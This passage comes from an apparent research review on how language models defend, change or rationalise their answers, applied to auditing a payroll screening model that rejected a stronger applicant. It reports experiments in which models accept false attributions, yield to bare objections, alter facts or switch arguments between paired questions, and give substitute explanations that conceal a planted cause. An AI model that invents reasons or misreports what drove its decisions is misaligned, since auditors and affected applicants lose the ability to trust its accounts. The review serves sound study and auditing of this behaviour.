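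The models may have had little reason to defend many of these choices. When Wu asked people to judge pairs from the same dataset, they agreed with its recorded preferences only 56.1% of the time. The models also accepted the false attribution more readily when their own first choice was the response that the dataset's annotators had rejected. The 91.4% figure therefore comes from choices that were often close, so we shouldn't expect the same rate when one applicant has a certificate and an extra year of experience.

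Wu then repeated the false attribution after a first answer that gave only a label, with no explanation. Acceptance of the false attribution rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. It fell in one model, and six detected the error almost every time, with or without an earlier explanation. Wu infers that some models recognise their choices by shallow text matching, which fails when there is little text to match.

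The message also asks why Response A is stronger, so a model that argues for A may be following that instruction rather than missing the mistake. The control can't separate these possibilities, because it asks the model to defend the response it actually chose. Either way, the result matters to an employer who stores only "accept" or "reject" and asks for reasons later. If the conversation contains no earlier rationale, some models will argue for whichever verdict they are told they gave.

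Wu's pilot with DeepSeek-V3 includes an example of such an argument. The model first preferred Response B because it tried to steer the conversation back to practical steps, and it called Response A unhelpful and repetitive. After the experimenter falsely said it had preferred A, the model wrote that A answered the user's request directly and that B introduced "an unnecessary and confusing tangent", criticizing the same change of direction it had praised one message earlier. DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of the 100 false attributions in that pilot, so the example shows only that such a reversal is possible. A similar reversal could lead the payroll model to call applicant B's background thin and applicant A's solid.

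People were much worse than most of the models at noticing swapped answers. Wu recruited 50 participants online, and each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for a justification showed the response the participant had rejected, under a heading that called it their choice. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose an explanation that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. The next page showed the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Justifications after unnoticed swaps were no shorter or quicker than those for people's actual choices, though some described the response the person had originally picked.

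The experiment follows earlier work on "choice blindness", in which people defended choosing faces they had not chosen. The models had both responses and their own earlier answer in the conversation, while the participants saw one response and had to rely on memory, so the experiment doesn't show that models monitor themselves better than people do.

### Attachment to one's own answer

Models seemed to give in easily to pressure in Wu's results, but under other conditions they stick to their earlier answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, gave a model two possible latitudes for a city and asked which was right. A second prompt repeated the question and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also reported the answer of an adviser, described as a second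 model, with an accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy.

Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. It answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 combinations of these conditions. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. When it received opposing advice, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers but only 39.2% of visible ones. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep an answer they could see.

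To test whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and planted a wrong first answer. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own visible answers, so it was evidently still reading the question. The researchers then returned to the latitude questions and told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, so seeing the answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it.

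This last result matters for how an auditor words a follow-up. When a model has screened A and B in separate conversations, its only information about those verdicts comes from the auditor's prompt. "You rejected A" and "the screening system rejected A" describe the same event, but on this evidence the first wording would make the model less likely to change the verdict, so some defences may result more from the word "you" than from anything in the applicants' files.

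Kumaran and colleagues also measured how far opposing advice should have moved the model. If p is its confidence in the first answer and q is the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives the confidence that should remain after the adviser picks the other option:

p′ = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

When q is 0.5, the adviser is guessing at random, so p′ equals p and the advice should not change the model's confidence. Yet with its first answer hidden, Gemma switched about half the time when its initial confidence was 0.77. With a 70% accurate adviser, it switched half the time at an initial confidence of 0.96, although the formula still gives the original answer a probability of 0.91. Overall, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as the formula prescribes, and supporting advice only 1.10 times as far. Gemma still overreacted to opposing advice when its first answer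 was visible, moving its confidence about twice as far as prescribed.

Sycophancy alone would not explain this pattern, since a sycophantic model should overvalue agreement as well as criticism. Kumaran and colleagues instead propose that models have a drive to stay consistent with their own visible answers and are also oversensitive to contradiction in general. In the payroll case, these two mechanisms work against each other, because the prompt shows the model its own verdicts and suggests that they conflict. The two effects were measured on latitude questions, which don't involve weighing a qualification such as a certificate, so their sizes are weak evidence of which would be stronger in the payroll case.

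### What "are you sure?" can repair

Challenging a model's answer often changes it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, whose audit of such tests appears below, cite an experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" flipped 46% of answers on average across ten models. Whether the new answers are better matters more. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested the effect of a user's attitude separately from that of any answer the user supplies. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B initially got 119 of 200 trivia questions right and 81 wrong. The table shows how these results changed after different second messages.

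| Second message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers broken (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Objects without offering another answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a plausible wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

The empty objection, which suggested no alternative answer, led the model to change 60% of its right answers to wrong ones and correct 15% of its wrong ones, halving its accuracy from about 60% to 30%. When an objection did supply an answer, the model tended to move toward it, whether it was right or wrong.

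Wrong answers that persisted when the question was repeated once were especially hard to correct. Asking several more times fixed two of the 81, and neither a new chat nor an option to abstain fixed any. Stating the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the phrasing. In tests on four models, a sentence from a reference document fixed 67% to 76% of such errors when it included the correct answer, and at most 12% when it did not.

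B's file resembles the useful kind of sentence, because it contains the facts that expose the inconsistency. The results for empty objections are harder to apply to screening. A model told that its trivia answer is wrong must still find the right one among many possible answers, but a screening verdict has only one alternative, so telling the model it was wrong to reject A amounts to telling it to accept A. An objection with no argument could therefore correct far more bad verdicts in screening than it did in trivia, but there is no reason to think it would leave the good ones unchanged. A model that reverses almost any verdict when it meets disapproval will also correct a dominance violation, and it will look as if the model recognized its mistake.

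Small changes in wording can also change the measured rate of yielding. The SycEval benchmark had reported more yielding when an objection came before the model's answer than when it came after. But at the two mildest levels of objection, only the early version named a specific alternative answer. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) added a late objection that also named one. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's suggestion by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. With naming held constant, late objections produced more yielding than early ones in three of five comparisons.

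The second confound was an instruction to reply with a single letter. Moving it from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B yield 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. The instruction's wording also changed slightly, but a later test that moved a sentence without rewording it also affected one model and not another. Llama 3.1 8B yielded 80.1% of the time when the objection included a single-letter instruction and 59.5% of the time when there was no format instruction. An auditor who ends the follow-up with "answer A or B only" may therefore get a different verdict from one who invites an explanation.

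Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies to each prompt. If they had used only the single most likely reply, a model that yields a fifth of the time would have appeared never to yield. All their models had at most eight billion parameters, and the percentages may be quite different in larger ones. But the confounds come from the prompts, so they could also arise when a model is asked a follow-up question about its screening decisions.

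### When changing the answer is the right response

One could object to this line of research that a challenge is information, and that a sensible model should take it into account. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) develop this idea in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, using more recent models. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong option, and varied who endorsed it.

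The models followed apparently credible sources, such as a professor or a textbook, far more often than they followed the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy increased. When the user and an outside source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Telling the models that only a private grader, rather than the user, would see the answer made little difference, although separate checks confirmed that they understood who would see it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models yield to a user's false belief mostly because a useful process goes wrong and they give an unsupported assertion too much weight as evidence. However, the same bare claim had more influence when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or a stranger.

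If this is right, it is not always good for a model to stick to its answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. But when the suggestion came from a reliable source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, even though half of the suggestions in this test were correct. Sonnet 5 did so 98% of the time. An auditor who saw Opus 5 stand by its rejection of applicant A could easily mistake a general reluctance to change its answer for a considered view.

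Experiments on two small open models lead to the same conclusion. Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 parameters that supported yielding to users. The models then yielded less and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from credible sources.

Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the support available when the model makes it, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. By that standard, the two files can justify a large change even if nobody expresses an opinion. Suppose the payroll model was 80% confident in each verdict when it gave it, and treat the two as independent. If B deserves to be accepted then so does A, so the verdicts cannot both be right. This eliminates a combination to which the model had implicitly given a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In the remaining 0.36, the rejection of A is right and the acceptance of B is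 wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The confidence that should remain in rejecting A is therefore

0.16 / 0.36 ≈ 44%.

The model's probability that A deserved rejection should fall from fairly high to slightly below 50%. The same calculation gives a 44% probability that accepting B was right, so the inconsistency alone doesn't show which verdict was wrong. The advertisement's two-year requirement settles that question in A's favour.

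So the objection holds for the follow-up but not for Wu's pressure message, which offered only an opinion. However, a model that changes its answer after any criticism will also accept A. Distinguishing it from a model that weighed the evidence requires pairs whose files give no reason to change the answer.

### Reasoning before the reply

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions that included a hint from the user or from a supposed Stanford professor, and found that reasoning usually reduced agreement with the hint. On questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly without a hint, the user's suggestion led it to a wrong answer 38.3% of the time when it answered directly and 8.2% of the time when it reasoned first. For o3-mini, the rates were 5.5% and 1.3%.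 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, gave up right answers more often with reasoning (17.2%) than without it (8.1%).

Reasoning also made the remaining sycophancy harder to recognise. In three open models, reasoning that led to a hinted answer had much the same length, vocabulary, sentence structure and tone as reasoning written without a hint, but its arguments were faulty. On factual questions, it most often supported a different answer, or none, before ending with the hinted one, and occasionally it contained invented facts or false calculations. On questions with no agreed answer, it typically praised the hinted option and left out the drawbacks. Reasoning that overcame a hint was no more open about it, and usually didn't mention it.

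All six models yielded more on subjective questions than on factual ones. Screening falls between the two, because whether A has a certificate is a matter of fact, but "depth" and "relevance" are open to one-sided argument. In the payroll case, such an argument would fluently describe B's three solid years and never mention A's four. A reader can't spot the omission from the paragraph alone and would need both files, as an auditor has.

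### Checking a file and solving a task

Asking a model to look again can make a good answer worse, but it can also bring out something the model ignored the first time. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, gave six models tax cases with a contradiction inserted. In one case, Alice and Bob file their taxes both jointly and separately in 2017. The models were told to return the tax due, or no answer if the facts did not determine one.

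The four models that were most accurate on ordinary cases declined to answer at most 15% of the contradictory ones. In 63% to 76% of cases, they gave the figure that would have been right without the inserted sentence. In a separate call, the researchers asked the same models only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, and the models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini, for example, had calculated Alice's tax as $6,621 without objection, but when asked only to check the facts, it identified the conflict over joint and separate filing. Repeating the original task three times and looking for disagreement among the solutions exposed only 11% to 35% of the contradictions.

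This is probably the most encouraging result for the follow-up, because it suggests that a model can find a problem that it did not flag when it first processed the file. If the payroll model overlooked A's certificate while deciding, asking it to check the file might lead it to notice the certificate. But a dominance violation differs from the tax contradictions because the tax models were given both conflicting statements from the start. The payroll model judged A without seeing B, which is enough to explain why it did not notice the conflict.

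Detection also depended on how strict the contradiction was. The four models caught at least 95% of conflicts over filing status, but only 30% to 59% of those over dependants, where a taxpayer was described as having a child and "no dependents". Those statements can both be true, since a child counts as a dependant only under certain conditions. Two screening verdicts resemble the second kind of conflict, because they contradict each other only if nothing else about the applicants matters. A model that doesn't object to them may have missed the conflict, or it may have treated as relevant a difference that the auditor considers irrelevant.

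Asking a model to check can also produce false alarms. The models wrongly reported a contradiction in at most 5.5% of the sound cases, but across all six models, they reported a missing required fact in 80% of those cases. Sadowski and Chudziak point out that the tax cases leave out details that a strict reader could demand. Most job applications do too, and a model that has to look for problems in A's file will very likely find some.

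### Carrying the results over to applicants

Auditors can follow up by complaining about a model's decision or by asking for a fresh comparison, and this choice may affect the result as much as the facts do. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) compared these two situations. In one, a user disputed the model's answer in conversation. In the other, the model saw the question, its original answer and the challenging answer in a single prompt, and picked the more accurate one. Kim and Khashabi expected models to yield more in conversation, and Wu cites their study as evidence that conversational framing has this effect. A complaint about A's rejection is therefore likely to produce more reversals than a request to compare A and B, even if both prompts contain the same files.

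No model in these experiments had to explain two conflicting verdicts. Each had one answer to keep or abandon, so keeping it only meant resisting the challenge. In the payroll case, keeping both verdicts requires a reason to prefer B, and the first rationales contain only vague ones. The tendency to keep an earlier answer, which Kumaran and colleagues measured, could therefore lead the model to produce a criterion it had never used. Their models answered with a single letter, so the experiment could not show whether this happens.

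The rates at which models yield to a challenge apply least well to applicant decisions. They come from trivia, exam questions and matters of preference, and the newest models tested are the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models that Shapira and colleagues studied. A model's answer should still depend on how the prompt presents the earlier verdict, including whether it attributes the verdict to the model, states a preferred outcome or includes the earlier reasons. An auditor controls all of these, usually without thinking of them as part of the evidence.

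## Experiments that catch reasons made up to fit an answer

A model that stands by both payroll verdicts has to explain why B was the better choice, and it may make up a reason. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows only that a model can write one. Researchers therefore need independent evidence of what caused the verdict. Some ask a question in both directions and check whether the reasons stay the same. Others introduce a cause themselves, so they know what a faithful explanation should mention.

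### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin and colleagues gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is book X longer than book Y?" and "Is book Y longer than book X?", asking each question separately. The questions covered facts such as film release dates, book lengths and the positions of towns and rivers. An automatic filter removed ambiguous pairs, so that exactly one question in each pair should have the answer Yes. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter and judged about 2% still ambiguous. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step before each answer.

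A wrong answer could be simple ignorance, so Arcuschin and colleagues call a pair unfaithful only if it meets three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differs by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of the same kind, such as which of two books is shorter, the model's answers lean towards Yes or No by at least 5 points from an even split.
- The question it gets wrong more often is the one whose correct answer goes against that lean.

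The first condition means that the model mostly gives one answer to both questions. Let p be its accuracy on the question whose answer is Yes and q its accuracy on the other. In 20 responses, it says Yes

10p + 10(1 − q) = 10(1 + p − q)

times. If p exceeds q by at least 0.5, that makes at least 15 Yes answers, where a model that knew the facts would give ten. The other two conditions check that the errors follow a general habit of the model and aren't scattered as guesses would be.

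GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short allowance for reasoning had the lowest, at 0.04%, which is two pairs. Differences in knowledge don't fully explain the rates, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning was about as accurate as the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had four times its rate (1.84% against 0.45%). For eight of the models with low rates, the researchers replaced the original responses with 100 new ones per question, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better.

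### The river and the salt flat

One of the flagged pairs concerns the Ajay River, in India at about 23° north, and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina at about 24° south, so the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each question 200 times.

When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model correctly answered No 198 times (99% accuracy). It compared the latitudes and noted that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered No 126 times (37% accuracy). In many of these responses, it argued that the two places are on different continents, so "south of" has no real meaning for them.

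Both "No" answers would be right if places on different continents could never be south of each other. But the model didn't use this strange rule for the first question, where it compared latitudes across the same two continents, so the inconsistency is clearer in its reasons than in its answers. A defence of the payroll verdicts may also rely on a rule that covers both, such as a preference for applicants from small companies. An auditor should then ask why that rule appears in neither of the original rationales.

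Arcuschin and colleagues also tested whether awkward geography caused the unfaithful pairs. They made 2,650 new pairs comparing the latitudes of places with nearly the same longitude, or the longitudes of places with nearly the same latitude. GPT-4o mini was still unfaithful on 9.06% of these pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 4.72%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were unfaithful on none.

### Altered facts, switched arguments and unreversed answers

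The researchers read 227 of the unfaithful pairs and found that models kept their preferred answer in several ways, including changing a fact between the two questions. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer Yes both when asked whether *The Great Hunt* was longer than *House of Leaves* and when asked the reverse, because it changed its page count for *The Great Hunt*. It always gave *House of Leaves* about 700 pages, but it gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 in seven of ten responses to the first question and about 600 in all ten responses to the second.

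Other responses switched arguments, as in the river example. When asked about two Californian postcodes, Gemini 1.5 Pro stated in some responses that postcodes rise from west to east, and in some responses to the reverse question that they rise from east to west. In a third pattern, the unreversed answer, the model reasons correctly in both directions but doesn't change its final Yes or No to match.

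A language model then sorted all the unfaithful pairs by pattern. The table shows the results for the eight models with at least 30 such pairs, excluding one that wasn't trained as an assistant. A pair can show more than one pattern, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Altered facts | Switched arguments | Unreversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.5% | 51% | 78% | 69% |
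| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.4% | 67% | 45% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.5% | 76% | 28% | 46% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.5% | 99% | 19% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 36% | 76% | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.1% | 88% | 41% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% | 14% | 8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.2% | 68% | 22% | 32% |

Arcuschin and colleagues warn against treating the patterns as a formal classification, because the boundaries between them are imprecise and automatic raters agreed only moderately on them. Still, the models clearly differ. Qwen 32B nearly always altered facts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly reasoned correctly and then gave the wrong final answer.

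All three patterns could appear when a model explains the payroll verdicts.

| Pattern | How it might run in the payroll case |
|---|---|
| Altered fact | "A has about two years in payroll. The rest was general accounts work." |
| Switched argument | "A lacks the depth of a payroll specialist. B exceeds the two years we require." |
| Unreversed answer | "A has more experience and the certificate, so accepting B was right." |

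An auditor can catch the altered fact by checking A's file, and the unreversed answer contradicts itself. The switched argument is harder to spot because an employer could reasonably want either a specialist or anyone who meets the minimum. The fault is that A had to meet the first standard and B only the second. The original rationales, "insufficient payroll depth" and "solid payroll background", are vague enough to hide the difference in standards.

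### Did the reasons follow the answer?

A more innocent explanation for these results is that the wording of a question may affect which facts a model recalls, and the model may then reason faithfully from those facts. In the example of the novels, asking whether *The Great Hunt* is longer could suggest a higher page count to the model. Its rationale would then faithfully report how it reasoned from a wrong page count, rather than justify a conclusion it had already reached. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the direction of causation.

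The researchers doubt that differences in recall explain all the unfaithful pairs. In 18% of the median model's unfaithful pairs, the model switched arguments without altering any facts, which recall can't explain. In another 52%, it altered facts but didn't switch arguments. The researchers find these suspicious too, because models often kept one fact fixed and changed only the one whose new value supported their answer. This is weaker evidence, because a suggestive question could have the same effect.

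They also trained a probe, a simple linear predictor, on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe used activations recorded before the model began to reason to predict how often the model would say Yes to a given kind of question. On kinds of question left out of the training, the best probe accounted for about 67% of the variation, so the lean towards Yes or No was partly present before the model had written any reasons. The probe predicts a general lean rather than the answer to a particular question, and it doesn't show that the lean caused the reasons.

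*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) supplies some of the missing causal evidence. The paper also reports that a model's final answer could be read from its activations before it reasoned. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a different answer, the model changed its answer accordingly. When they pushed it towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented false facts that supported the answer and sometimes gave true facts that did not. Quite often the facts were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them either. So fixing an answer in advance can lead a model to make up reasons for it, at least when researchers fix the answer artificially.

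Recall should matter less in screening than in trivia, because A's certificate is written in the file and the model doesn't have to remember it. The model can still misread the file, but if the facts it states change with the question, simple error is a less likely explanation than it would be in trivia.

Letting a model decline a question spares it from defending an answer it has no basis for, but this helped some models more than others. When Arcuschin and colleagues allowed "N/A" as an answer, the rate of unfaithful pairs fell from 0.49% to 0.06% for ChatGPT-4o, but only from 13.49% to 12.81% for GPT-4o mini. More reasoning sometimes made things worse. With a short reasoning limit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to commit to an answer at least once on 27% of the questions. With a much longer limit, that share fell to 6.5%, but its rate of unfaithful pairs rose from 0.04% to 0.25%. On some questions,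 it had used the extra reasoning to make up grounds for a Yes or a No. A model could also make up grounds if an employer insists on a reason for preferring B and rules out a tie.

### Asking a model why it left something out

Arcuschin and colleagues had to infer what caused the answers in their pairs. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted the cause and then asked the model about it. Their design is the closest published one to the follow-up.

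The researchers used three open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they reply. They gave each model 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They chose requests for which one item, in this example Albert Einstein, almost always appeared in the answer. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out, and the model continued writing as if the sentence were its own.

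The sentence came with either an extreme reason, that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans, or a plausible one, that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. After the model produced its list, the researchers asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" They ran each request 100 times with each kind of reason.

The table shows how often the item stayed on the list despite the inserted sentence, and how often the model disclosed the inserted reason when asked.

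| Model | Item stayed, extreme reason | Item stayed, plausible reason | Disclosed extreme reason | Disclosed plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted sentence, the item appeared on more than 99% of lists, so the sentence caused most of the omissions. On average, the three models disclosed extreme reasons about 8% of the time and plausible ones about 40% of the time.

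These figures may understate disclosure. Hao and colleagues write in one place that they asked the question only when the model had omitted the item, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 lists. If they asked every time, some models had to explain an omission that hadn't happened. Suppose the item stayed on a share h of the lists, and the model never disclosed the reason in those cases. With an overall disclosure rate d, the rate among real omissions would be

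d / (1 − h).

For DeepSeek-R1 and plausible reasons, this gives 0.353 / 0.564, or about 63% instead of 35%. The correction is much smaller elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1's figure for extreme reasons rises only from 5% to 7%, so disclosure of those reasons is still rare.

The scoring was also strict, counting a reply as disclosure only if it restated the inserted reason as the model's own. "I had decided to leave Einstein out" would not have counted, though it might have been the most accurate reply. Qwen3-235B dropped the item about equally often with either kind of reason, which suggests that the instruction to avoid Einstein mattered more than the reason attached to it.

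### The substitute explanations

Many models that didn't disclose the reason gave a different one, such as covering a range of scientific fields or mentioning deserving scientists whom Einstein overshadowed. Some cited a preference for scientists who did most of their work in the 20th century, but that criterion doesn't exclude Einstein, who published special relativity in 1905 and general relativity in 1915.

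These are after-the-fact criteria. Each sounds like something a careful list-maker might have considered, and a reader who saw only the reply would have little reason to doubt most of them. In the payroll case, a model would be doing the same thing if it said it chose B for "balance in the team" when something else caused the choice.

In a case study, researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 an extreme instruction to omit Abraham Lincoln from a list of important American presidents. The model's explanation for the omission depended on where they put the instruction. When it was in the user's message, the model said it had left Lincoln out "solely because you explicitly instructed me". When it was in the system prompt, which a company typically writes and its users don't see, the model said the list favoured presidents who had changed the country's borders or form of government. It gave a similar answer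 when the instruction was in its reasoning section.

However, the system prompt in this case study also told the model that its reasoning was private and that users couldn't see it without permission. A model could take that as a request for discretion. Many employers will also want some confidentiality, so a screening model might not reveal an employer's instruction when a rejected applicant asks for reasons. One case study isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

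Hao and colleagues suspect that sycophancy plays a part. In Qwen3-8B, activations during the substitute explanations correlated with a direction associated with sycophancy and, less strongly, with one associated with dishonesty. The highest correlations among 50 topics were 0.56 and 0.41, respectively. A polite reply to any awkward question might produce similar correlations, so these are weak evidence that the model was trying to please or deceive anyone.

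The inserted reasons are artificial, especially the extreme ones. A model trained to be courteous may avoid repeating a declaration of hatred that it would never have written unprompted. The plausible reasons are a better guide to hiring, and the models disclosed them much more often, which suggests that a model will more readily report a reason that sounds respectable. If a concern about depth had influenced the decision in the payroll case, the model might report it, but it might not report that A's name had counted against A.

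Screening may also be harder in one respect, because the models in this experiment had a written sentence that named the cause, and some described it accurately when asked. If A lost because of a badly converted file or by chance, there may be no such sentence for the model to report.

### Reasons that appear only in the reasoning

Researchers can find such gaps without asking a model for an explanation. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints that pointed to an answer, such as a suggestion from the user. When a hint influenced the answer, a keyword search found a reference to it in about 87.5% of the reasoning sections but only 28.6% of the final answers.

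*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) checks whether the reasoning and the answer each mention the hint in every case. The reasoning did in 87.8% of cases, and the answer did in 32.8%. The answer mentioned a hint that the reasoning had left out in only 0.5% of cases. By subtraction, both mentioned it in 32.3% of cases, only the reasoning did in 55.5%, and neither did in 11.7%.

A model can mention a hint without admitting that the hint influenced it, and long reasoning has more chances to contain a keyword than a short answer does. The models also weren't asked what influenced them, so they weren't denying the hint's influence when they left it out. Still, it is useful to employers that the reasoning mentions hints more often than the answers do. If a screening system stores the model's reasoning with its verdict, an auditor can check that reasoning for the real cause of A's rejection before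 questioning the model.

A model's stored reasoning can also include doubts that its final answer omits. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two Indian films came out later, and it made up different dates for one of them depending on how they phrased the question. Uncertainty about the dates appeared in 32% of its reasoning sections but in none of its final answers.

### Inventing an explanation on request

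A model that defends both payroll verdicts needs an explanation that makes them consistent. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tests how well models can produce such explanations when asked. In its opening example, Cassie hates coffee but buys it every day. Both can be true if her job includes fetching coffee for her colleagues.

The researchers gave 13 models 195 pairs of apparently contradictory sentences and asked for a plausible explanation that would resolve each contradiction. Another model, J, judged the results. For a first statement p, a second statement h and an explanation e, the explanation succeeds if

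J(p and e together, h) = "entails" and J(p, e) ≠ "contradicts".

The explanation must be consistent with the first statement, and anyone who accepts both should find the second statement very likely.

Success rates ranged from 11% for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to about 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models did much better when they reasoned before answering; GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 35% to 62%. But within the reasoning runs, doubling the output length was associated with 44% lower odds of success, even after adjusting for the model and for how contradictory people found the pair. On 79 explanations where two human annotators agreed with each other, the judge agreed with them 82% of the time.

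Suppose p is "A has everything B has, and a payroll certificate as well" and h is "The company was right to prefer B". A model could explain the choice by saying that the post is temporary and A will accept only permanent work. This explanation would do well on both tests, but neither measures whether it is true. Chan and colleagues leave that to a later stage, in which someone checks the explanation against the evidence.

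The 63% success rate is measured against a demanding standard, since an explanation has to make the second statement highly likely. A busy manager might accept a much weaker explanation. Depending on the model and setting, between 9% and 34% of the explanations contradicted the first statement. In the payroll case, such an explanation would conflict with A's file, and an auditor could easily find the conflict.

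If a capable model can often reconcile two statements it has only just seen, its ability to find a difference between A and B is weak evidence of how it first judged them. To learn whether the model used the new criterion, an auditor would have to check its other decisions for signs of that criterion.

### False and faulty reasons in hiring tests

Studies of hiring contain fewer examples of made-up reasons, partly because it is harder to prove there that a reason is false. Arcuschin and colleagues chose factual questions to avoid this difficulty, noting that several valid arguments may exist where judgment is subjective. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for influences that significantly change a model's decision to interview someone but never appear in its reasoning. This can reveal an omission without proof that the stated reasons are false.

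In their audit of four screening models, Roy and colleagues also checked whether each justification was consistent with the verdict and the résumé. They compared pairs of assessments of the same applicant. New faults appeared in the justification in all 93 cases where the verdict had reversed, and in only 8 of the 2,098 cases where it had not.

The first figure is less surprising than it looks. If an applicant's qualifications haven't changed, a model that reverses a sound verdict must either misdescribe them or give reasons that don't support the new verdict. A correction can still come with good reasons, as when a model changes its verdict on A and points to B's file and the wording of the advertisement. But the result shows how readily a justification goes wrong along with the verdict, so agreement between the two shouldn't reassure anyone.

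In the clearest case of an untrue reason in hiring, Castleman and colleagues found that some models cited "better formatting" when choosing between equally qualified candidates. The researchers noticed this while reading outputs by hand and don't report how often it happened. They suspect that models pick a winner even when there isn't one because they were trained to answer decisively. Most models also declared fewer ties when the résumés signalled race or gender openly, for example through an award from a professional association, than when only the names did. Some of the stated reasons may therefore have stood in for demographic ones, though the study doesn't trace individual explanations to their causes.

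None of these experiments showed a model its own dominance violation and asked it to explain. The candidates in the formatting example were equal, so any small difference, real or invented, was enough to decide between them. To defend choosing B over A, a model would need a reason strong enough to outweigh a year's experience and a certificate, and "better formatting" would be a poor reason even if it were true.

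## Stated reasons compared with the pattern of many decisions

If "better formatting" really affects a model's decisions, well-formatted applications should do better overall. To test this, researchers give the model many cases that differ in known ways, estimate how much weight each factor carries in its decisions, and compare those weights with the reasons it gives.

### Estimating the main driver of a choice

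Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options and name the most important attribute for each choice. In one task, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Other tasks compared public policies or software. The researchers used 400 pairs to estimate the attributes' weights and held out 100 for testing. Each pair appeared in four versions, which varied the order of the options and attributes, and the model answered each version three times.

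For each model and topic, they fitted the formula

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄.

Here p is the probability that the model chooses the first option, and each d is the first option's level on an attribute minus the second's, which ranges from −2 to 2. Each β is the weight of an attribute, except β₀, which measures a general lean towards the first option. The product βd is an attribute's contribution to the choice. The main driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the option the formula predicts.

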